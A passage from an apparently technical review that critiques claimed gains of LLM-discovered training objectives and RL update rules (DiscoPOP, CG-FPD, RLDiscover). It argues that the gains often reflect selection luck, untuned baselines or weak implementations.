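| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 | 76.13 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 | 78.68 |

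DBAQL is another blend of logistic and exponential losses. It had the highest MT-Bench score in the search but did worse than both DPO models on AlpacaEval.

DiscoPOP's clearest gain is on AlpacaEval, where it beat Lu and colleagues' own DPO model by about two points on both measures. It beat the official DPO model by 0.05 points on the length-controlled measure. The two DPO models differ by 1.92 points on that measure, almost as much as DiscoPOP's lead over the weaker one. On summarisation, DPO beat DiscoPOP on both measures in the table.

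The printed standard errors make these differences look more certain than they are. In a separate AlpacaEval comparison against the SFT model, DiscoPOP had a length-controlled win rate of 65.18%, and the paper's own DPO model had 63.34%. The standard errors were about 0.3, so the difference appears significant. But the official DPO model scored 59.88%, 3.5 points below the paper's own DPO model. The standard errors reflect uncertainty from the sample of test questions but not the variation between training runs, which appears to be much larger.

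### How much luck a search of 100 adds

DiscoPOP leads DPO by 0.028 on MT-Bench. The benchmark has 160 graded answers, so the lead amounts to about four and a half points out of a possible 1,600. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports MT-Bench scores to one decimal place, and at that precision DPO and DiscoPOP would tie at 7.9.

The selection effect could easily be this large. DiscoPOP ranked sixth among the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues list. If 100 candidates were equally good, chance alone would put the sixth-highest score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest about 2.5.

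To express this in MT-Bench points, we need to know how much the score varies between repeats of the same training, which Lu and colleagues did not measure. The two DPO models offer a rough estimate. Their scores differ by 0.078, and dividing by √2 gives a standard deviation of 0.055. We would then expect luck to add 0.14 points to the best candidate's score and 0.09 to the sixth best's, and even 0.09 is three times DiscoPOP's lead.

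Two scores are a very weak basis for this estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 0.02 to 1.7. The official model may also differ from the reproduction for reasons other than chance, such as software versions. The published log of one search run contains two more useful scores. One is from the accidental DPO run at β = 0.025. The other, 7.872, is from a loss close to plain DPO that weighted pairs slightly differently according to their position in the batch. The four scores together have a standard deviation of 0.034, with a confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.13. The sixth best of 100 would then be about 0.05 above the mean through luck alone, and DiscoPOP is 0.056 above the mean of the four.

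These estimates assume that all 100 candidates were as good as DPO, but of the 14 losses with a score in the log, 13 did worse than DPO and only five reached 7.84. If about 35 of the 100 were serious contenders, the best candidate's expected gain from luck would fall to about 2.1 standard deviations and the sixth best's to about 1.0. At a standard deviation of 0.034, luck could still account for all of DiscoPOP's lead over DPO, but only part of its lead over the mean of the four.

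AlpacaEval gives a more direct check because it played no part in the search. All seven listed losses beat both DPO models on MT-Bench, but on AlpacaEval their average win rate was 11.6%, and so was the average of the two DPO models. On the length-controlled measure, the discovered losses averaged 13.3% and the DPO models 13.8%. The average advantage vanished on the new benchmark, as one would expect if much of it came from selection. (MT-Bench uses two-part conversations and AlpacaEval single questions, so some losses may really be better at one than the other.)

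DiscoPOP, PADLL and a third loss, AQFL, kept an advantage on AlpacaEval. But Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP from the seven after seeing the results on these other tasks, partly for its performance and partly for its unusual shape. AlpacaEval was therefore held out from the search but not from the choice of winner, and the best of seven equally good candidates would, on average, score about 1.35 standard deviations above their mean by chance. Retraining DPO and DiscoPOP with five or ten new seeds would have removed most of this uncertainty using a small fraction of the search's compute.

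### The β sweep on film reviews

Lu and colleagues varied β in only one experiment. They trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, using nine values of β from 0.01 to 5 and a single learning rate. They plotted how positive the reviews were against how far each model had moved from the reference model. For β between 0.025 and 0.1, the models trained with DiscoPOP wrote more positive reviews than those trained with DPO and moved less. At 0.5 and 1, their reviews were still generally more positive.

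This is the fairest of their comparisons because they tried the same range of β for DPO and DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP did well in it. However, they averaged each point over ten sets of generated reviews and describe no repeated training runs. Kruzhilov's result also means that sweeping β at one learning rate may have missed DPO's best settings.

The same experiment showed that DiscoPOP is sensitive to β and had trouble converging at 0.01 and below and at 2.5 and above. At 0.01, the model wrote mostly negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the local minimum. The formula supports this, because lowering β stretches the curve. At 0.01, the wrong-way slope runs from ρ = −11.9 to ρ = 7.2, so a pair must move five times as far as at 0.05 to get over the hump. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and training collapsed. Lu and colleagues think gradient clipping might prevent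 this.

Users may well run DiscoPOP at a different β from the one used in the search. TRL, the training library that Lu and colleagues used, now offers DiscoPOP, and its documentation page *dpo trainer* lists a default β of 0.1, twice the 0.05 used in the search. DiscoPOP worked at 0.1 on film reviews, but the published chat results all use the search's β.

### Alfano and colleagues' tuned baselines

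Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, did more to tune their baselines. They worked in simulation, where training takes little compute and the true reward is known. A four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn from preference pairs to walk without using one leg. An agent that had mastered the new task earned a reward of 3,900. They tested clean data, data with 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, and a mixed-quality set in which many pairs compared two good or two bad attempts.

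Alfano and colleagues found new losses by evolving small neural networks, training 256 agents in each of 256 generations, or about 65,500 inner training runs per loss. For the hand-designed losses, they searched each algorithm's specific hyperparameters separately for every dataset and reported the best result. The discovered losses kept fixed hyperparameters on other datasets, which if anything favoured the baselines. But Alfano and colleagues don't say how many settings they tried, and they list a single learning rate.

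The table gives mean returns over 25 agents. CPO adds an imitation term to a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. The SLiC-HF loss stops pushing two answers apart once the gap between them exceeds a margin.

| Loss | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| SLiC-HF | 3,255 | 2,478 | 2,329 | 1,135 |
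| SLiC-HF with no margin limit | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 1,569 |
| Discovered, logistic function kept | 3,789 | 3,210 | 3,813 | 3,279 |
| Discovered, all functions learned | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

The first discovered loss came from the data with 10% of labels flipped and the second from the data with 30% flipped. On all four datasets, the second beat every existing loss that Alfano and colleagues tested. Its lead with 30% of labels flipped was far larger than the variation between seeds.

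Even so, two results suggest that the baselines were still some way from their best settings. First, Alfano and colleagues removed SLiC-HF's margin limit, treated the result as a new algorithm, and found that it scored 1,288 points higher with 10% of labels flipped. But an unlimited margin is an extreme value of a setting that SLiC-HF already has, so their search over its hyperparameters evidently did not try large enough values.

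The second concerns CPO. When the search kept the logistic function and evolved the rest, it always found something close to CPO, with different coefficients on its terms. In the table, this loss scores 846 points above CPO with 10% of labels flipped and 1,279 above it with 30% flipped. The version of CPO in this comparison has no adjustable weight on the imitation term. If the discovered loss is as close to CPO as described, most of the gain on noisy data came from one or two scalars that a researcher could have tuned by hand. Learning all the functions added only 21 points with 10% flipped and 138 with 30% flipped.

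A new form helped more on mixed-quality data. A loss evolved on this data, with all its functions learned, scored 3,627, compared with 3,210 for the adjusted version of CPO. However, when the search covered two-stage methods and kept the logistic function, it rediscovered DPO. Tens of thousands of training runs produced no loss in that family better than this hand-designed one.

The loss that evolved on data with 30% of labels flipped gives almost no weight to a pair of attempts when the agent currently favours the rejected one, and more weight as the agent comes to favour the preferred one. DiscoPOP and PADLL also put less weight on pairs that look wrong. Two different search methods arrived at a similar feature, which makes it more plausible that the feature is useful when labels are unreliable.

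The evolved losses did not transfer to language models. Alfano and colleagues found that those resembling CPO performed like CPO, while those with all functions learned performed poorly. They instead wrote a new loss by hand, TA-MPO, which starts with imitation and gradually shifts to preferences. On AlpacaEval, with a different judge from DiscoPOP's tests, TA-MPO beat DPO on three combinations of model and dataset, by 35.4% to 30.7%, 39.4% to 37.9% and 41.6% to 32.8%. DPO scored higher on the first combination when controlling for length.

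They tuned less here, trying three schedules for TA-MPO but listing a single setting for DPO (β = 0.05, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷). They also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights and often needs a higher learning rate, so the DPO model may have been undertrained. They did publish a sweep over the target margin for one baseline, SimPO. The best margin raised SimPO's win rate in the first case from 32.5% to 33.6%, which reduced TA-MPO's lead from 2.9 points to 1.8.

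### Later comparisons

No published study seems to have retested DiscoPOP against DPO with both β and the learning rate tuned. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of DPO with other hand-designed losses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, including DPO, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They conclude that, after tuning, all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. The results in their tables are slightly better for DPO's rivals than this conclusion suggests. On an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons on the ArenaHard benchmark and DPO won 19.0%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

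β had a large effect in that study. Adding and tuning it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores of ORPO and ASFT, two losses that originally lacked it, by 3.5 and 8.3 points. DiscoPOP's lead over the weaker DPO model was 2.0 points. Tuning β would probably help DPO less, since its recipe already used a sensible value, but a gain of two points would close the gap.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found one difference that remained after tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, losses that compare the two answers in a pair beat losses that score each answer separately. DiscoPOP and DPO both depend only on ρ, so they belong to the better group, where the other differences were small.

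In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, not including DiscoPOP, on school mathematics problems and found none significantly better. The result is weaker than it sounds because Li ran each variant at its published default settings and with only five seeds. Results varied so much that even a 4.1-point gain missed the strict threshold for significance. A bug had also prevented the seed from changing the order of the training data. After fixing it, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each, and the variant IPO scored 52.2% to DPO's 49.1%, with very little variation between seeds. The ranking also depended on model size, with SimPO last on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and first on a 7-billion-parameter one.

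Changing DPO's loss can sometimes produce gains that a change in β does not explain. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a coefficient α to DPO that makes the model's answers less varied. Because setting α to 0.9 might have acted like a smaller β, the researchers also ran plain DPO with β lowered by the same 10%, from 0.01 to 0.009. The lower β did not reproduce the gain, and it made results worse on many tasks. This tested only one alternative value, but Lu and colleagues report no equivalent test for DiscoPOP on chat.

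## Evolved update rules with a final tuning stage, against PPO and SAC

GPT-4 wrote DiscoPOP's constants into its code along with the formula. In a search published in March 2026, language models first evolve whole reinforcement learning update rules, and a separate final stage then tunes the constants in the winning rules. The tuned rules scored more than twice as high as PPO on Swimmer, a simulated swimming task. However, the paper describes this tuning stage only for the evolved rules, and PPO appears to overtake them on Swimmer after a change to one setting, the discount factor.

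### Evolving a whole update rule

The search extends REvolve, an earlier system in which language models evolved reward functions. Each candidate is a Python class containing a complete learning procedure. After reading the candidates' scores, training metrics and error messages, the language model either rewrites one major mechanism of a candidate or merges parts of two. The search ran for 10 generations and gave each candidate 25 training runs across five tasks: CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, LunarLander and HalfCheetah.

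The developers wanted unfamiliar rules, so their prompts banned policy gradients, value functions and the other mechanisms that PPO and SAC rely on, which was a considerable handicap. They ran the search twice with GPT-5.2 and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus, dropped Claude's rules because they scored much lower, and kept the best rule from each GPT-5.2 run.

The first winner, CG-FPD, learns a model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and uses it to plan. At each update it samples short sequences of actions close to what the policy would do, predicts how each would turn out, and gives sequence i a score Sᵢ. After a few rounds of refinement towards high-scoring sequences, it computes a target:

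target action = Σ wᵢ × (first action of sequence i), with wᵢ proportional to exp(Sᵢ / τ)

The policy then learns to imitate the target. A small τ makes the target nearly a copy of the best sequence's first action, and a large τ averages the first actions of all the sequences. Someone also has to choose the planning horizon, the number of sequences and the weights on the parts of the score. The second winner, DF-CWP-CP, improves the policy by differentiating predicted rewards through a learned model, and gives less weight to low-confidence predictions.

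### Tuning on one side

In the final stage, a language model proposed a range for each constant in a winning rule. The developers sampled settings from these ranges and kept the best. They did this because a new rule has no established good settings. PPO's defaults come from years of use, but nobody had run CG-FPD before, so its first constants could easily have been poor.

This is a good reason to tune the evolved rules, but it doesn't justify leaving the baselines untuned. Inherited defaults can work tolerably on many tasks and still be bad on a particular one. The results reported for the evolved rules are their best after tuning for each environment.

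They compared their rules with four baselines: PPO, its simpler relative A2C, DQN (which learns the value of each action and requires discrete actions) and SAC (which reuses stored experience and rewards varied actions). They report that the baselines used a policy network with two layers of 256 tanh units and the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0003, but describe no search over the baselines' settings. They gave the evolved rules the same policy network and optimiser, and argue that any difference in performance is therefore due to the update rule.

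That argument rules out only the factors they held fixed. GPUOpen's documentation page for a tool that launches PPO, *schola.scripts.sb3.launch.PPOSettings*, lists ten numerical settings besides the learning rate, including a discount factor of 0.99, a clipping range of 0.2 and an entropy coefficient of zero. These are internal constants of PPO, just as τ is of CG-FPD, so matching the networks does not remove the tuning confound.

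Even with matching policy networks, the methods differ because CG-FPD also trains networks that predict dynamics, rewards and the end of an episode. Sharing a network can also hurt a baseline that normally uses a different one. For example, Stable Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, uses ReLU units instead of tanh by default for SAC, to match the original SAC paper.

### Wins and losses

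The table gives mean scores over five seeds. The third column shows DQN for the first three tasks and SAC for the rest. PPO and both evolved rules got perfect scores on two further tasks, CartPole and Inverted Pendulum.

| Task | PPO | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −128.1 | −147.8 | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| LunarLander | 246.6 | 250.1 | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| Acrobot | −63.5 | −61.9 | −90.6 | −78.7 |
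| HalfCheetah | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Reacher | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |

CG-FPD beat the best baseline on MountainCar and Swimmer and lost to it on the other six tasks in the table. DF-CWP-CP also won on LunarLander, but by less than the spread between its seeds. The developers call the results competitive, which is fair for rules that could not use value functions. But any claim that the rules improve on PPO and SAC depends heavily on Swimmer, where the margin is by far the largest.

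The evolution did not use Swimmer, so overfitting during the search can't explain the result. But Swimmer isn't a fully held-out task, because its scores also come after the tuning stage.

### Why a discount of 0.99 fails on Swimmer

The swimmer is a chain of three sticks connected by two joints. Its reward at each step is its forward speed, measured at the front joint, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues asked in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (2022) why standard reinforcement learning algorithms barely reached 100 on this task when simple evolutionary methods easily passed 300.

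They found that the two groups of methods were solving different problems. Evolutionary methods compare total rewards over the whole episode, while reinforcement learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum. At a discount factor of 0.99, the last step counts for about 0.00004 times as much as the first. The swimmer can get a burst of speed at the start by throwing its tail forward, but then it is stuck. At this discount factor, the burst is worth more than swimming like a snake, which is slower at first but continues for the whole episode.

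To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the burst earns 1.5 per step for 50 steps and nothing afterwards, while the snake earns a steady 0.35 per step.

| Discount factor | Value of the burst | Value of the snake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 59 | 35 |
| 0.999 | 73 | 221 |
| 0.9999 | 75 | 333 |
| 1 (the reported score) | 75 | 350 |

An agent that learns the burst at 0.99 has therefore optimised its objective correctly. More training, more seeds or a better optimiser would not help, so the experimenter has to change the discount factor.

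Franceschetti and colleagues set the discount to 0.9999 and trained four algorithms: SAC, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), TQC (a variant of SAC) and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO). All four scored above 300, although two were unstable. Stable Baselines3's *TD3 Agent playing Swimmer-v3* gives a score of 359 for the published TD3 agent. These runs don't perfectly isolate the effect of the discount, since Stable Baselines3's *TRPO Agent playing Swimmer-v3* also lists other settings, such as 20 critic updates per batch.

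PPO was not among the four, but *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 334 for it on Swimmer. The settings came from PPO's original paper, except for the discount factor, which was changed to 0.9999 for Swimmer. Stable Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing Swimmer-v3* uses the same discount factor, along with normalised observations and an added time feature.

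### The 2026 scores beside a corrected PPO

The developers of CG-FPD don't give a discount factor when describing the baselines. Their PPO score of 95.0 on Swimmer is typical of an uncorrected agent. The comparison table in Tianshou's *Benchmark*, the documentation of another reinforcement learning library, lists PPO scores between 67 and 120 on this task from four sources.

| Agent | Discount | Task version | Steps | Seeds | Score |
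|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2026 baseline | not given | v4 | 1 million | 5 | 95 |
| SAC, 2026 baseline | not given | v4 | 1 million | 5 | 88 |
| CG-FPD, tuned | – | v4 | 1 million | 5 | 248 |
| PPO, Raffin and colleagues | 0.9999 | v4 | 1 million | 10 | 334 |
| SAC, Raffin and colleagues | 0.9999 | v4 | 1 million | 10 | 240 |
| PPO, SLM Lab's *SLM-Lab Benchmarks* | tuned | v5 | 4 million | 4 | 229 |

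The closest available comparison is with Raffin and colleagues, who used the same task version and number of steps. Their PPO leads CG-FPD by 86 points, about 3.6 times the standard error of the difference, and their SAC roughly ties with it. The older v3 results are probably comparable too. According to Gym, which published the task, v3 added optional arguments and v4 switched to newer software for the physics simulator.

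The scoring methods are less well matched. The 2026 figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and Raffin and colleagues mention no such selection. If theirs are final scores, the comparison favours CG-FPD, and PPO's real lead is larger. Their networks may also have differed from the one fixed in 2026. SLM Lab's PPO did use two layers of 256 tanh units and reached 229, so that network doesn't limit PPO to scores around 95. However, it trained for four times as many steps, and SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark* reports averages over the last 100 checkpoints, a stricter measure than the best checkpoint's score.

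A discount of 0.9999 doesn't work well for every algorithm. Raffin and colleagues' DDPG scored only 25 with it. In November 2024, RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of tuned settings, lowered the discount for SAC and TQC on Swimmer-v4 to get more consistent results. The best value evidently depends on the algorithm, so a baseline needs its own search rather than a value copied from another paper.

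CG-FPD's score of 248 is still interesting, because the rule plans over a short horizon. It looks less far ahead than PPO does even at 0.99, which should make it more likely to settle for the burst. Some other part of the rule may have led it to sustained swimming, or the tuning stage may have found constants that did. The results table has only tuned scores for the evolved rules, so we can't tell which.

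### MountainCar and HalfCheetah

In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, losing one point per step, and the worst possible score is −200. PPO averaged −128.1 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 44.6. Four runs at −110 and one failure at −200 would give a similar mean (−128) and standard deviation (40), so a single failed run could account for most of PPO's deficit.

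Stable Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing MountainCar-v0* reports −108.2 for one agent with tuned settings, close to CG-FPD's −105.8. That agent kept the discount at 0.99 but collected experience in short batches from 16 parallel copies of the task and normalised its observations. It also trained for a million steps, twice as long as the agents in the 2026 comparison, and the score of a single published agent may partly reflect luck. CG-FPD may therefore learn this task faster than PPO, but the evidence that it reaches a better final score is weak.

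On HalfCheetah, a running task, CG-FPD scored 2,408 and PPO scored 1,579. That PPO score is only a little below several other reported results. Raffin and colleagues got 1,770, and most of the older results that Tianshou collects are between 1,670 and 1,800. But Tianshou's own PPO reached 5,784 within a million steps, more than twice CG-FPD's score. The same implementation scored only 67 on Swimmer, so settings that work well on one task can work very badly on another.

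SAC beat CG-FPD on HalfCheetah with 4,989, even though it too was a weak baseline. Raffin and colleagues' SAC scored 10,538 and Tianshou's scored 12,139. The developers' own bibliography describes one source as reporting about 12,750 for strong baselines. The task versions differ (the 2026 comparison used v5, Raffin and colleagues v4), but a version change seems unlikely to explain a twofold gap. The tanh network is one possible cause. Some runs may also have failed, since SAC's standard deviation across seeds was 2,668.

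### Scoring the best checkpoint

The developers evaluated each agent every 5,000 steps, which gives 200 checkpoints in a million-step run. They picked the checkpoint with the highest return, tested it again over 100 episodes and averaged the results over seeds. Retesting removes most of the effect of luck on the first score. They describe the same procedure for every algorithm.

Even so, the procedure favours methods whose performance fluctuates. Suppose one agent stays at 200 throughout training while another swings between 50 and 250, averaging 150. The second wins on its best checkpoint. The developers say that both evolved rules often reached high performance and then lost it before training ended. The measure is useful to someone who can test many saved policies in a simulator and keep the best one. It is a much weaker guide to how well the rule will perform when training stops at a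 fixed point.

The search also selected candidates by the highest return in each run, so stable learning gave a candidate no direct advantage. Neither PPO nor SAC was designed to maximise peak return. Reporting final scores alongside the peaks would have shown how much this criterion mattered.

### What a matched stage would have required

The same language model could have proposed ranges for the baselines' constants. The developers would then have sampled as many settings for each baseline as for each evolved rule, with the same training length, and kept the best setting for each environment. The final comparison would need fresh seeds for both the evolved rules and the baselines.

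PPO and A2C can run on all ten tasks, DQN on four and SAC on six, which makes 30 combinations of algorithm and task. Testing 20 settings once for each combination would take 600 runs, as many as the search used to evaluate 24 candidates. A check on Swimmer alone, with four discount factors and five seeds for each, would take only 20 PPO runs, fewer than the search used to evaluate one candidate. Raffin and colleagues report that a million-step PPO run takes about 10 minutes on a CPU, so this check might take three or four hours.

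Software for such a search already existed. The Stable Baselines3 documentation page *RL Baselines3 Zoo* gives a command that tunes PPO on MountainCar by random search, with 1,000 trials of at most 50,000 steps each. Together, the trials take no more steps than 100 runs at the length used for MountainCar in 2026. Short trials favour settings that learn quickly, so the best few would still need full-length runs.

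The search would have had to include discounts above 0.99 to catch the problem on Swimmer. SLM Lab's example search covers 0.98 to 0.999, and in the invented example above, the snake is already worth three times the burst at 0.999. Information about Swimmer's discount was also easy to find. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium tasks used in the 2026 comparison, distributes Kallinteris's Swimmer dataset, *Expert*. Kallinteris trained PPO for it with a discount of 1 and cited Franceschetti and colleagues as the reason.

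## RLDiscover started from a weak and from a strong baseline

The CG-FPD paper did not report its baselines at better settings, so only scores from other projects show how much a stronger PPO would have changed its result. RLDiscover, published in October 2026, comes closer to a direct test. Li and colleagues twice had a language model evolve the SAC algorithm on nine tasks, starting once from their own implementation and once from open-source implementations that were mostly stronger. The median gain was 20.1% from their own code and 2.6% from the open-source code.

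### How RLDiscover searches

RLDiscover can evolve PPO, SAC (which learns from stored experience) or DQN (which learns the value of each action). The language model can rewrite five functions in each program. The encoder prepares observations for the network, the value target is the number that the critic learns to predict, and the critic loss penalises errors in that prediction. The other two are the policy loss and an exploration bonus added to the reward. The search first rewrites one function at a time, then merges the best versions and rewrites whole programs. It has a budget of 240 candidates per run, about 230 of which reach training. Candidates pass through three stages, and most drop out early:

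| Stage | Candidates | Training steps | Seeds | GPU-hours for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 50,000 | 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 18 | 200,000 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 million | 3 | 29 |

A run takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 1,330 if every candidate went straight to the last stage. However, the first stage can discard programs that learn slowly at first but would have finished well.

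### The same nine tasks from two starts

The two headline medians that Li and colleagues report aren't directly comparable. The 39.8% median, with their own SAC as the baseline, covers 17 tasks, while the 2.6% median covers only the nine locomotion tasks. On some of the other eight, their own SAC barely learned. In one of these, where a robot arm pushes an object, the mean return rose from 5 to 1,825, giving the project its most dramatic figure, a 363-fold improvement.

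The next table compares the two starting points on the nine tasks they share. The open-source code was Yarats and Kostrikov's PyTorch version of SAC for the first four tasks, where the maximum score is 1,000, and CleanRL for the last five. Except on HalfCheetah, the scores in the open-source columns are approximate because they were calculated from published percentage gaps.

| Task | Own SAC | Evolved from it | Gain | Open-source SAC | Evolved from it | Gain |
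|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | 302 | 647 | 114.0% | 713 | 856 | 20.0% |
| walker-walk | 680 | 971 | 42.9% | 968 | 973 | 0.5% |
| walker-run | 488 | 586 | 20.1% | 753 | 772 | 2.6% |
| quadruped-walk | 932 | 940 | 0.9% | 925 | 941 | 1.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 77.7% | 11,002 | 11,065 | 0.6% |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 12.4% | 2,360 | 2,830 | 20.0% |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,429 | 39.8% | 4,670 | 4,690 | 0.4% |
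| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5.6% | 5,160 | 5,640 | 9.3% |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 1.4% | 4,080 | 5,190 | 27.3% |

In ascending order, the gains from the researchers' own code are 0.9, 1.4, 5.6, 12.4, 20.1, 39.8, 42.9, 77.7 and 114.0%, so the median is 20.1%. The gains from the open-source code are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.7, 2.6, 9.3, 20.0, 20.0 and 27.3%, with a median of 2.6%.

Replacing the researchers' SAC with the stronger open-source version, without any search, would have changed the nine scores by a median of +20.3%, which is as large as the median gain from evolving the researchers' version.

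The headline median gain of 39.8% also depends heavily on one task, Walker2d, whose gain is the middle value of the 17. Li and colleagues mention in an appendix that they resumed the Walker2d search after it had produced a winner scoring about 4,560, a gain of 17%. With that earlier winner, the median across the 17 tasks would have been 20.1%.

### Catching up with existing code

The problem is clearest on HalfCheetah. The program evolved in the first search scored 9,054, well below the unmodified CleanRL program's 11,002, and evolving CleanRL's program added only 63 points. A paper that reported only the first search could truthfully have claimed a 78% improvement over SAC.

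The program evolved from the researchers' own code beat the untouched open-source code on five of the nine tasks. On two of these, quadruped-walk and Hopper, the researchers' own SAC was already slightly ahead before the search. It started behind on the other seven tasks, and the evolved program finished ahead on three of them: walker-walk by 0.3%, Humanoid by 2% and Walker2d by 16%. The Walker2d win came only after the search was resumed, since the earlier winner scored 4,560 and the open-source code scored 4,670. Across all nine tasks, the median lead over the untouched open-source code was 0.3%.

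Noise does not explain most of these gains. On cheetah-run, walker-walk, walker-run, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, every training run of the evolved program beat every run of the program it started from. The search improved the weaker code, but much of the improvement only brought it up to the level of existing code.

The strong program had little room to improve on two of the tasks. On walker-walk, the open-source SAC scored 968 out of 1,000 and could not have gained more than about 3%, and on quadruped-walk, both starting programs scored above 920. Limited room is a weaker explanation for the results on HalfCheetah, which has no such ceiling, and on walker-run, where the open-source SAC started at 753 and gained only 19 points.

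A better objection is that the result of a single search depends on luck. Li and colleagues ran three more searches on HalfCheetah, starting from their own SAC, while testing parts of their method. The winners' average score was equivalent to about 11,400, slightly above the score of the program evolved from CleanRL. Selection may have inflated this average, whereas the 9,054 comes from a separate re-test. Still, evolution from the weaker start can probably reach CleanRL's level on HalfCheetah, and the gap in the table may overstate the lasting disadvantage of starting with weak code.

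Li and colleagues note that the average gap between the two implementations shrank from 23.4% before evolution to 13.1% afterwards. They conclude that the search made up for roughly half of the difference in implementation quality. If the search had only improved SAC itself, both implementations should have gained similar amounts, leaving the gap about the same.

### Implementation strength as an apparent gain

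The two versions of SAC had the same network size and hyperparameters, including a learning rate of 0.0003 and a discount factor of 0.99. The nine-task comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of code quality rather than tuning. It shows that a researcher can match every listed setting and still have a baseline that scores less than half as much as it should.

This problem also affected early comparisons between PPO, a standard baseline for discovered objectives, and its forerunner, TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine features in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling rewards and normalising observations, that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. The TRPO code lacked them. The researchers removed these features from PPO, added them to TRPO and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The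 features affected scores more than the choice between PPO's and TRPO's update did, and accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

Differences in score can also come from outside the algorithm. In tests by Hundal and colleagues, the original PPO code scored about 2.09 million on the Atari game Atlantis, while two other libraries scored 0.88 and 0.95 million. The original code allowed longer episodes, and when the researchers gave it the same limit as the others, its score fell to 0.85 million.

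A baseline can also score much worse in a competitor's paper than in its own. Tianshou lists a HalfCheetah score for SAC of about 10,400 from the paper that introduced SAC, but 2,347 from the paper that introduced the rival method TD3. The two papers may have used different versions of SAC or of the task. The 5,094 in RLDiscover is between these two scores, and CleanRL's 11,002 is close to the scores from other libraries.

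*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports a similar result from mathematics. It compares a complex evolutionary system with two much simpler ways of sampling programs from a language model. On one problem, where lower is better, all three improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem by hand so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, a far larger improvement than search had produced with the original setup.

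### PPO and DQN with SAC's settings

RLDiscover also improved PPO on all five tasks tested, by a median of 83.6%, and DQN on all four, by a median of 32.1%. Li and colleagues did not run a second search from stronger code for either algorithm. They acknowledge that they reused the hyperparameters and training budgets from SAC without adjusting them, and they therefore treat the evolved scores as a lower bound. But this choice also weakened the baselines, which makes the percentage gains hard to interpret.

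Scores from other projects give a rough idea of how weak they were. The last column below lists Tianshou's results after a million steps for PPO, and the unevolved baseline's scores from the CG-FPD comparison for DQN.

| Algorithm and task | RLDiscover baseline | Evolved | Unevolved algorithm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 1,724 | 4,234 | 5,784 |
| PPO, Ant | 776 | 2,789 | 3,258 |
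| PPO, Hopper | 1,920 | 3,525 | 2,609 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,023 | 4,440 | 3,589 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 607 | 809 | 787 |
| DQN, LunarLander | 67 | 175 | 250 |
| DQN, MountainCar | −200 | −145 | −148 |
| DQN, Acrobot | −91 | −87 | −62 |

Both outside sources report the best point in training, which raises their scores, and some task versions differ. Even so, the evolved programs with the two largest PPO gains, on Ant and HalfCheetah, still scored below an ordinary PPO. The Hopper result is more impressive because evolved PPO scored 35% above Tianshou's. None of the evolved DQN programs in the table clearly beat an ordinary DQN. The DQN baseline failed MountainCar on all ten seeds, and its exploration schedule, an obvious thing to tune, was outside the five functions the search could change.

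Some of the evolved changes restored features that better code already had. The starting PPO program passed observations to the network unchanged, but all five winners clipped or compressed them. The winner on Walker2d clipped them to between −10 and 10, which Engstrom and colleagues give as the usual range in standard PPO code. RLDiscover's starting DQN used a squared-error loss, and three of the four winners replaced it with a loss less sensitive to large errors, like the one in the 2015 version of DQN.

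Other changes were close to hyperparameter tuning. Four of the five PPO winners narrowed the clipping range during training, and four used a schedule for λ, which controls how PPO estimates advantages. A search over PPO's ordinary settings might have recovered part of these gains.

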